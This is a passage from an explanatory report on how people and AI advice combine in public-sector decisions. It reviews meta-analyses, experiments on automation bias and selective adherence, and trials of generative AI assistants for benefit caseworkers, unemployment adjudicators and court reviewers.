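| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely between experiments. Decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options, showed losses. Creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, showed gains, but there were only 34 effect sizes for these and their average was not reliably different from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was reliable. Choosing whether to pay or refuse a claim is a decision task, while drafting a letter to the claimant is a creation task.

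Whether the person or the AI was better alone made the largest difference. One group of researchers had used the same experimental design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If so, an officer who knows the benefit rules well would have a higher *h* and better values of *c* and *o*.

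The average may overstate the losses. Recchia and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. Researchers also chose the tasks, and many recruited students or online workers who had no experience with those tasks.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) think that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. Participants typically judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without finding out whether they had been right. Berger and colleagues re-analysed all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis, and only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The average effect of combining human and AI, compared with the better of the two alone, was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17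 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. Where the AI gave explanations, there was a clear loss without feedback (−0.31) and a possible gain with it (+0.30).

The evidence for this is tentative, because none of the experiments randomly assigned which participants received feedback. The finding fits the theory of trust, since an officer can hardly develop good resolution if nobody tells her which recommendations were wrong. It is also a concern for benefit offices, where such feedback is scarce.

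### Have better models changed the result?

The 2024 meta-analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Its three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since repeated it for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026). They used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers, and the system updates its results as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026, it included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

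Much as in 2024, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure was −0.23 in 2024, but the margins of error overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured how the AI did alone, so the figure also comes from a small part of the evidence. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so the models in it are older and weaker than those a council could buy in December 2026.

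As models improve, the AI is more often the better partner. In the newer experiments, AI alone clearly outperformed people in decision tasks, while the two were closer in creation tasks. By the arithmetic above, this makes it harder for a reviewer to add anything. A more encouraging result for designers is that combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only an association, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

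In medicine, too, AI advice can improve people's decisions without making them more accurate than the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial in which 70 clinicians worked through diagnostic cases. They scored 75% with conventional resources, and 82% or 85% with a language model that set out where its opinion and theirs differed, depending on who gave an opinion first. The model alone scored 90%, but this was not significantly different statistically from the clinicians' assisted scores. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, which also found that AI usually helped clinicians, but that full complementarity, where the two together outperform either alone, was rarer than expected.

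Part of the difficulty is that people seldom know the answer when the AI does not. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people and a small language model, GPT-5 mini, the same questions, which ranged from general knowledge to detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions. It was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9%. People therefore had the right answer to about 29% of the questions the model got wrong (8.9 ÷ 31.1), close to the 30% in the table above. A rule that picked between the two answers based on each side's confidence was just 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the model alone.

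Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model's suggestions were right, but did not reliably rise where they were wrong. In the formula, this raised *c* but had little effect on *o*.

People and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone, even when the AI is better overall, if people see only the cases where the AI is weak. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. An AI checker and groups of people rated the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. The checker was right 87.7% of the time and the people's majority verdict 80.6%, but on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences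 and the checker decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when people also had search results and quotations, but not the checker's verdict.

This gain depends on the AI's confidence figure reflecting how likely it is to be right. The method also departs from the co-pilot model, because the AI alone decided about 85% of the cases. A council that needs an officer to decide every claim could still use the idea to divide her time, so that she looks quickly at claims where the system is reliably confident and reads the others in full.

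Another method is to have people and machines judge separately, then combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models did best, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. In a housing office, an officer would decide the claim before seeing any recommendation, and someone would look again if her decision and the recommendation differed. This could catch the retired driver's case, though it would save little time.

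### What accuracy leaves out

The formula counts every error as equal. In the first row of the table, the officer corrects 30 errors and creates 45, so she makes the system less accurate. But suppose the 30 are wrongful refusals, each costing a claimant £1,560 in rent support, and the 45 are payments of the same amount to people who did not qualify. If the council recovers two-thirds of each payment, it loses £520 a time. She has prevented £46,800 of harm and caused £23,400, so her review is worth having although it lowers accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medical scans and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, also judges a reviewer's effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe.

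Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how errors are distributed among claimants. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claimants receive money from relatives, and 60 of the system's 100 errors concern them. The system is 90% accurate, but it is wrong about 60% of this group and about 4% of everyone else. An officer who corrected 30 errors in either group would raise joint accuracy by the same amount, but correcting them in the larger group would leave the unfairness in place.

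A correct outcome does not show that the council reached it properly. If the system recommends refusing a claim because of a deposit that does not count under the rules, and the claimant is in fact ineligible for another reason, the decision counts as accurate. The claimant has still received a false reason and would have prepared the wrong appeal. People may also find a decision more legitimate if an officer has heard their explanation, even when it goes against them.

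If the law reserves a decision for an official, the council cannot choose the AI alone, however accurate it is. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, comparing assisted people with unaided people can be the right test. Assisted people usually do better. Comparing them with the AI alone is still useful, because it shows how many correct recommendations the council's officers are overturning.

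## Do officials follow AI advice too readily in experiments?

In most experiments on public decisions, people do not follow AI advice too readily. They usually reject it when they can see good evidence against it. Several experiments suggest a different weakness, selective adherence, in which people follow advice more often when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes. An officer who does this may correct the system's errors about some claimants but accept the same errors about others.

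### Three teachers and a score

The best-known experiments come from the Netherlands. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, asked participants to imagine they sat on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers on trial contracts. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. All participants read that the score was 95% accurate. Some read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced it, and the others that consultants had.

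The teachers scored 4, 6 and 8, but the one who scored 4 never had the worst written evaluation. A participant who dismissed her was therefore following the score over the evaluation. The scenario resembles the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithmic score despite a good record.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for automation bias by checking whether people followed the same advice more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from human experts. In the first study, with 605 Dutch citizens, 11.5% dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when the score came from an algorithm and 11.9% when it came from consultants. In the second, with 904 citizens, the figures were 10.8% and 9.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Citizens were suitable participants because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

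The score seems to have had little influence. In the first study, 11.2% of the algorithm group dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. That is almost as many as dismissed the lowest scorer, so some participants who appeared to follow the algorithm may have chosen carelessly. There was no group without a score for comparison.

Rejecting the score was not necessarily right either, because the teachers were invented and nobody could say which of them would have done badly. If the score really was 95% accurate, some of the people who rejected it may have relied on it too little.

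### A Moroccan surname

In the second study, some participants saw a typical Dutch surname for the lowest-scoring teacher, and others saw El Amrani, a name common among Dutch people of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 8.6% dismissed her when she had a Dutch name and 12.3% when she had the Moroccan one.

This selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the system treats both groups equally. Suppose the council's system wrongly recommends refusing 100 claimants from a minority and 100 from the majority. If officers accept 50 of the recommendations against the minority and 40 of those against the majority, they wrongly refuse ten more people from the minority than from the majority, a disparity that an audit of the software alone would miss.

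The evidence for the effect is fairly weak. The percentages correspond to about 47 people in one group and 35 in the other. The difference was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.04), which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but not in the usual two-sided test (p = 0.08). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, which is a good reason to use the one-sided test. But when they excluded participants who had misread the task, the gap narrowed to 9.5% against 7% and was no longer significant.

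The table shows how often participants of Dutch descent dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The civil servants took part in the third study.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Citizens, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

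Among citizens, nearly all of the gap came from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected a larger gap for algorithms, because an algorithm's apparent objectivity might give people an excuse to act on their prejudices. The gaps, one point for the algorithm and almost seven for the consultants, did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that algorithms reduce selective adherence. But it leaves very little evidence for selective adherence to algorithms in particular.

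### Civil servants after a scandal

The third study repeated the task with 1,345 Dutch civil servants from ministries, local government, the police and other bodies. This time the lowest-scoring teacher always had the best written evaluation. The civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (4.8% dismissed her) than when it came from consultants (8.6%). They were also less likely to dismiss her if she had a Moroccan name (5.0%) than a Dutch one (8.3%).

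The participants answered in February 2021, a few weeks after the childcare benefits scandal had brought down the Dutch government. When asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms, a third of all participants named the scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to both algorithms and discrimination. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that was not statistically significant.

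That comparison supports their explanation for the distrust of algorithms, but it doesn't explain why civil servants treated the teacher with the Moroccan name more favourably. The civil servants may have wanted to appear unprejudiced, especially as the survey panel had links to the government. Professional training may also explain it, though Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among highly educated officials. They would have needed to survey civil servants before the scandal or citizens after it to separate these explanations. If the scandal was the cause, nobody knows how long its effect lasted.

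### What police officers already thought

Prior beliefs include professional experience as well as stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short cases: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case, the officer had to choose between two places to intercept the fleeing suspects. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the places.

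The researchers first interviewed officers to find out which place would seem right to them. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in a fast car, so a place near the motorway, but not one near the next town, fitted the officers' professional judgment. The AI recommended one of the two places at random, with or without a short explanation.

Officers rated their trust in each recommendation from 1 to 7. Trust averaged about 5.3 when the advice fitted professional judgment and 4.9 when it did not, a small but statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

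Selten and colleagues conclude that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think. Their evidence is better for trust than for following, because they do not report how often officers followed each kind of advice. Their equation linking trust to behaviour gives a rough estimate that officers would follow about 57% of recommendations at the lower level of trust and 59% at the higher one. This difference in trust would therefore change few decisions by itself, although advice that clashes with officers' experience could also affect their behaviour in other ways.

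If the pattern holds in a benefits office, it would help officers catch some errors but not others. An experienced housing officer who knows that families often lend each other money would be suspicious of a refusal based on £200 from a son, but a colleague who believes that many claimants hide income would find it convincing. Selten and colleagues also point out that a system designed to be fairer than its users will often contradict them, and so may fail to persuade them.

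### Risk scores and race

Most US experiments of this kind concern risk scores in criminal justice, which estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Ben Green and Yiling Chen published two such experiments in 2019. Members of the public read details of arrests and predicted the risk of reoffending, with or without a score. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary, participants followed the score more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. Green and Chen called these unequal responses "disparate interactions".

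In another 2019 experiment, Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that a score did not significantly change people's predictions, even when participants learned how accurate the score was or earned money for correct answers. But Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2022) found that people trusted algorithmic risk assessments more than those of human experts, even when they had read that the algorithm did no better than ordinary people.

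Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that the 2019 experiments compared a score only with no advice. People who respond unequally to a score might respond the same way to a probation officer's opinion, so the experiments cannot show whether it matters that the advice comes from an algorithm. A council choosing between an AI system and a human adviser needs to know this, but the comparison with no advice is more useful to a council deciding whether to give its officers any advice at all.

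### Fair and discriminatory advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. For the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. The participants were not recruited as public officials, but their task resembled that of an officer who reviews recommendations about individuals.

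The experiment's applicants were real people from an earlier stage, in which 528 members of the public did sums for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, a "fair" one that ignored gender and nationality and a "generic" one that used both and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans.

Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one of the two AIs. Those with the generic AI read beforehand that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done, and that applicant received money too.

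The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they did not follow either very often. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants were two steps apart, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe this behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

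The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Those deciding alone favoured women, those advised by the fair AI showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Weak influence can skew hiring if it always works in the same direction. If an AI recommends the man in each of 100 pairs of one man and one woman, a recruiter who accepts its advice 55 times hires 55 men and 45 women. Her override rate of 45% nevertheless looks like proof of independent judgment.

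Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that their oversight did not prevent discrimination partly because they put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### A warning on every case

The professionals with the generic AI read one general warning about discrimination. A more specific warning, shown with each recommendation, might work better. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 members of the American public, who decided whether to grant offenders parole.

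Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was against one ethnic group and which facts about the offender contributed to that bias. The recommendations and charts were simulated, and the recommendations were right exactly half the time.

The charts did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, which was 58.9% without them and 56.6% with them. Someone who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about half the time, so the advice had only a modest influence either way. Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

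Daish and colleagues report that the decisions became fairer. For each participant, they measured the gap between accuracy on Black offenders and accuracy on white offenders, regardless of which was higher. The average gap was 27 percentage points when people decided alone, 17 with AI advice, and 11 with both the advice and the charts.

However, chance alone would make this measure shrink as the number of decisions grows. With four decisions about each group, one extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points, while with 16 it creates a gap of about six. An unbiased person who is right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions, close to the reported figures. Daish and colleagues say a simulation they ran beforehand had ruled out a significant effect of this kind, but an experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would be much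 more convincing.

### Why the results differ

These experiments seem to contradict the earlier one, in which students followed 65% of an automated aid's wrong instructions, but the tasks had little in common. The students had to steer and watch gauges at the same time, and they had repeatedly seen the aid give correct instructions. The Dutch citizens had only one decision to make and no experience with the algorithm.

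The experiments on public decisions also differ from each other.

| Experiment | Who decided | Comparison | Evidence besides the advice | Did the choice affect anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Citizens and civil servants | Algorithm or consultants | A written evaluation that contradicted the score | No |
| Selten and colleagues | Police officers | Advice that fitted or contradicted professional judgment | A map, and the officers' own experience | No |
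| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human resources and banking professionals | No AI, fair AI or discriminatory AI | A list of the applicant's characteristics | Yes, through pay |
| Daish and colleagues | Members of the public | No AI, AI, or AI with charts | The offender's record and personal details | No |

The visibility of contrary evidence probably matters most. In the teacher experiments, the evaluation was in the same table as the score, so participants could not miss the conflict between them. The housing officer would have to open the form to find the claimant's explanation. The experiments show that people consider contrary evidence when they are shown it, but do not test whether people would look for it.

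What counts as a bias also depends on the comparison. If officers followed 40% of an algorithm's wrong recommendations and 40% of a consultant's, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test would show no automation bias, even though overreliance would still be a serious problem for claimants.

The type of participant made less difference than one might expect. Police officers, bank staff and ordinary citizens all gave AI advice limited weight. The clearest contrast is between Dutch citizens and Dutch civil servants, and the scandal happened between those two surveys.

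### The thousandth case

At 30 claims a day, the housing officer reaches her thousandth claim in the seventh week. By then she has probably learned from experience that checks rarely turn up an error. A participant in the teacher experiment had only read that the score was 95% accurate, which is likely to have less effect than experience.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc similarly warn, in discussing their own results, that officials may defer more as they gain experience with systems that perform well. They call for experiments in which people use the same algorithm repeatedly. Selten and colleagues want field trials, where police officers work in teams and have to decide quickly.

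In a survey experiment with 190 Chinese traffic police, using AI made officers feel less accountable because they felt they had less discretion. Airline pilots who felt accountable checked their automation more carefully, so officers who gradually come to see decisions as the system's may check less carefully.

An experiment that records only one decision per person cannot show how often each person defers to AI advice. If 11% of participants follow a score, one person in nine may always defer to scores, or everyone may defer about one time in nine. A council could find and retrain officers who always defer, but if everyone defers occasionally, it would do better to change the screen or the workload.

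Rejecting the advice also took no extra effort in the teacher experiments, since participants could dismiss one teacher as easily as another. In the housing office, accepting a recommendation may take one click, while overriding it can mean a phone call, a written justification and a question from the manager about the daily target. Officials who readily overrule a score in a survey may do so less often when it delays their next claim.

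## What happens when caseworkers get generative AI assistants?

Caseworkers generally like generative AI assistants, but whether the assistants improve their work depends on the task. Three trials published in 2026 measured this using realistic cases. Assistants helped people answer questions about food assistance and check requests for court judgments. They did not, on average, help unemployment adjudicators write better questionnaires or finish them faster. Governments have also tested general office assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, with thousands of staff, mostly by asking staff how much time they saved.

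### Food-assistance questions

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly known as food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. A government office decides each application, but caseworkers at nonprofits help people apply. These caseworkers may deal with a dozen or more programmes, so they can hardly be experts in each. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbot suggestions would help 125 of these caseworkers in Los Angeles give accurate answers.

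The researchers used GPT-4 to draft multiple-choice questions about the kinds of errors that auditors find in real SNAP cases, and former auditors verified the answers. One question was about how a client should report a cash gift from a relative, which counts as income under California's rules. The 125 caseworkers each answered 45 questions without looking anything up. Thirty-one worked alone, and the other 94 saw a suggestion with every question.

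Gosciak and colleagues collected right and wrong suggestions in advance from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They showed these to the caseworkers instead of giving them a live chatbot, and controlled how many wrong ones each person saw.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
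| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The unaided score is low because the questions were hard. They covered mistakes that government staff make, and random guessing would have scored 20–25%. The best chatbots raised the score by 27 percentage points. The typical question took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

The researchers measured the harm from wrong suggestions using the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

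| Difficulty | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

Gosciak and colleagues put the average loss from a wrong suggestion at 18 points, close to the difference in the table. The loss was largest on easy questions, where many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. But there were only four easy questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the small unaided group had done well on them. Some of that group's success may have been luck, which would make the loss look larger than it was.

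The caseworkers were about equally accurate for male and female invented clients, and for older and younger ones. This was true with and without suggestions, so there was no sign that they treated these groups differently.

### The underreliance plateau

Caseworkers with a nearly perfect chatbot still got about one question in four wrong, although the right answer was usually on the screen. On hard questions, unaided caseworkers scored 22% and those with a completely accurate chatbot scored 65%, though they could have scored 100% by copying its answers.

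Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers' accuracy rises with the chatbot's until the chatbot is right about 80% of the time, then starts to lag behind, and gains little once the chatbot passes 90%. They call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They expect real chatbots to keep improving, so they consider it a much larger problem when caseworkers don't use good advice than when bad advice misleads them.

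The gap between the caseworkers and the best chatbots is large and clear, but the flattening in caseworkers' accuracy is less certain. Accuracy rose by 16 points between the low and medium groups of chatbots and by only three between the medium and high groups, but the medium group had 17 caseworkers, so its average could easily be several points off.

Caseworkers rejected good advice partly because they could not tell how good it was. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so their trust had almost no resolution in Lee and See's terms. They said they followed about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement did not vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. How often a caseworker had agreed with earlier suggestions predicted agreement better.

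They also had only their own knowledge to check suggestions against. On the 35 questions with both right and wrong suggestions, they answered correctly 73% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19% of the time when it was wrong. By the formula for joint accuracy, people with those rates would be more accurate if they copied every suggestion from a chatbot that is right more than about 41% of the time.

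Inattention may be another reason. The researchers included a question in the middle of the test that people could pass only by reading the instructions closely, and 37% failed it. The results look the same whether a caseworker distrusts a suggestion or never reads it, but better evidence of the chatbot's accuracy would address only the distrust. Those who failed the question did not score significantly lower than the others, so inattention is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

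### Fourteen weeks of real use

In the experiment, a suggestion appeared with every question, but in daily work a caseworker has to decide to ask for one. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports a 14-week pilot in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County used a chatbot from Nava, a company that builds technology for public services. The chatbot draws its answers from approved sources and links to them.

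About 65% of the caseworkers tried the assistant, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week. Use declined over time. It was higher at sites that handled new clients quickly than at those that managed cases over a long period, and some of the heaviest users worked where the organisation kept encouraging staff to use the assistant. Because caseworkers asked only about one question a week, even a large gain in accuracy per question would change little of their work.

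Opinions of the chatbot were mixed. In a survey, 40% of respondents were keen enough to count as "promoters". The net promoter score, the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of critics, was 11, so about 29% were critics. The pilot produced no clear evidence that the chatbot made the work less burdensome, partly because few people answered the final survey.

Chen and colleagues also say that the chatbot improves accuracy by an estimated 40%. This appears to be the relative gain in the experiment, where average accuracy rose from 49% to 70%, rather than a result from the pilot. The experiment also tested the chatbot under more favorable conditions than real use would. Experts had picked the most helpful of the correct suggestions, and half the caseworkers who saw suggestions had a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate. Nava's real chatbot got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right.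 On a set of 89 questions, its accuracy fell from 85% to 76% when it answered in its own words.

### Questions for unemployment claims

Magesh and colleagues tested a tool that drafts questions for claimants and employers in Colorado unemployment insurance claims. When someone leaves a job, the state pays benefits only if the reason meets its rules. The worker and the employer may give different accounts, so an adjudicator writes to one or both for more facts. This can take weeks, and many adjudicators keep their own lists of questions to copy from.

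The tool first suggests topics to ask about, such as an employer's claim that the worker fell asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among them and can add instructions. The tool then drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit. It runs on Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta that the researchers trained further on the work of experienced adjudicators. The state required claimants' data to stay on systems it controlled, so the researchers chose models that could run there rather than the strongest commercial ones.

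Eight adjudicators worked through old claims in which someone had quit a job. Each handled about ten claims a week, alternating weeks with and without the tool. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing how either had been written.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful and said they would use it regularly or sometimes. Half thought it saved them time, but the researchers' timings showed an average saving of four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily be chance. Reviewers had no significant preference between questionnaires written with and without the tool. Those written with it averaged 4.3 questions instead of 3.8, so claimants and employers would have had slightly more to answer.

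The tool saved little time because the adjudicators edited its drafts. They finished some simple claims faster, but on complex ones, correcting the draft took up the time it had saved. They left the draft unchanged in only 22% of cases and almost never discarded it and started again. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited versions to the raw drafts, so an agency that discouraged editing would speed up the work but get worse questionnaires.

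### Better than the old files

Reviewers also compared some of the new questionnaires with those adjudicators had originally sent for the same claims. They preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the old questionnaires in 31%. If the researchers had stopped there, the state would have had good staff ratings and an apparent improvement in quality, and agencies often buy products on that much evidence.

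But the reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that the trial's adjudicators wrote without AI to the old ones, choosing them in 56% of comparisons and the old ones in 26%. Something about the trial other than the AI tool had improved the work.

Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Managers had helped choose the participants, who may have been better than the average adjudicator. The participants also worked without the pressure of a backlog and had all the relevant information on one screen. Finally, people often take more care when they know they are being studied, which is called the Hawthorne effect. The trial cannot separate these explanations, but a state might get better questionnaires by giving adjudicators more time and a better screen.

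The researchers argue that the tool would probably improve quality during a surge in claims, when agencies hire inexperienced staff and everyone is in a hurry. This is plausible, because the model's drafts did better than old questionnaires written under ordinary working conditions. But the comparison covered only 90 pairs, and the preference for the drafts was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Hurried adjudicators might also edit the drafts less carefully than the eight in the trial did.

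The tool may have narrowed the differences between adjudicators. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. With the tool, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers strongly preferred their aided questionnaires to their unaided ones. Reviewers rated these two below their colleagues when they worked without the tool, but the gap disappeared when they used it. If so, less would depend on which adjudicator handled a claim.

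However, two people is a very small sample, and the researchers selected them based on their own survey answers. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the tool helps less experienced staff, but they did not group the adjudicators by experience. A trial with new recruits would test this better. It would also need to send the questions to real claimants. Nobody answered the questions in this trial, so it is unknown whether they would have led to faster or more accurate decisions.

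### Debt cases in Los Angeles

A default judgment is a court's decision in favour of one side because the other has not responded. In debt-collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so court staff may be the only people who check whether the claim is sound. They have an average of four minutes per case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first.

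The researchers built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. It checks each case file, which is about 55 pages long, against seven requirements, such as that the creditor sued within four years of the last payment. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", explains why, and cites a quotation or table with a link to the page. The software first confirms that the cited passage is in the file.

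In the trial, 66 law students had 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with or without the assistant. Unaided students judged about 88% of the requirements correctly and aided students about 94%, a gain of 5.3 percentage points. The aided students were also 26% faster. The gains were largest where students had to find the answer in many pages of evidence. For example, accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%.

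The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time. Aided students did slightly better than the assistant on six of the seven requirements. This may be a case of complementarity, though the researchers had not shown that the advantage was statistically significant. The students caught most of the assistant's errors, but on every kind of requirement they were at some risk of following a wrong recommendation where unaided students had answered correctly.

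When students decided whether to reject a case outright, the assistant mostly helped creditors by preventing wrongful rejections. Aided students accepted 91% of the valid cases, compared with 82% for unaided students. Of the 11 reviews in which the case should have been rejected, aided students got nine right and unaided students eight. The assistant helped defendants more when the creditor had asked for too much money, which aided students noticed in 17 of 18 reviews and unaided students in 11.

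The court itself rarely rejects valid claims. In a random sample of 92 requests, it had rejected none on any of the grounds the researchers checked, although six had major defects. An assistant might therefore help court staff differently from the students, by pointing out defects that staff now miss.

The students also had up to ten minutes for each case and a checklist that the court does not normally use. Judging by the reported saving, unaided students took about 49 seconds per requirement, or nearly six minutes for all seven, while aided students took a little over four minutes, about as long as court staff already spend. The court might therefore get more accurate reviews, but not necessarily faster ones.

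Worledge and colleagues also changed defendants' names to suggest a different race or gender, which hardly affected the assistant's accuracy. They tested only the software, so the test could not detect selective adherence by reviewers. The researchers are planning a year-long study with the court.

### Why the court assistant worked better

| | Gosciak and colleagues | Magesh and colleagues | Worledge and colleagues |
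|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about benefit rules | Draft questions to claimants and employers | Check court files against seven requirements |
| Model | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3 8B, with extra training | GPT-4.1 |
| Users | Nonprofit caseworkers with about four years' experience | Fairly experienced adjudicators | Law students new to the task |
| How they could check the AI | From their own knowledge | By judging what else to ask | By opening the cited page |
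| What the researchers measured | Share of correct answers, and time | Reviewers' preferences, and time | Share of correct judgments, and time |
| Effect on quality | Large gain | No average gain | Modest gain |
| Effect on speed | None | None | 26% faster |

The court assistant was the only one that saved time, and its advice was the easiest to check. A reviewer may need several minutes of reading to find the date of the last payment, but can confirm it in seconds once the assistant has found it. But an adjudicator judging whether a draft questionnaire is complete has to work out for herself what she would want to know, which is most of the work of writing it.

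Citations make it easy for a reviewer to confirm what the assistant found, but they do not show what it overlooked, such as the retired driver's note about the loan.

How well the users did without AI also matters. The nonprofit caseworkers got only half the questions right on their own, so a chatbot had plenty of room to help. The Colorado adjudicators already wrote good questionnaires under the conditions of the trial. The trial included only eight adjudicators, so it could also have missed a small average benefit.

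All of these models were old by December 2026, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes, but human reviewers' results may not improve as much. Gosciak and colleagues controlled how accurate the suggestions were, and caseworkers failed to use much of the advice even when all of it was right. For Colorado, a stronger model might write drafts that need less editing, if the state could run it on its own systems.

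### Time savings that staff report

General office assistants write emails, summarise documents and search files, but usually don't advise on decisions about people. Evaluations of these assistants are much larger than the three trials but measure less. In the UK's cross-government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2024, participants reported in a survey that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The trial had no comparison group.

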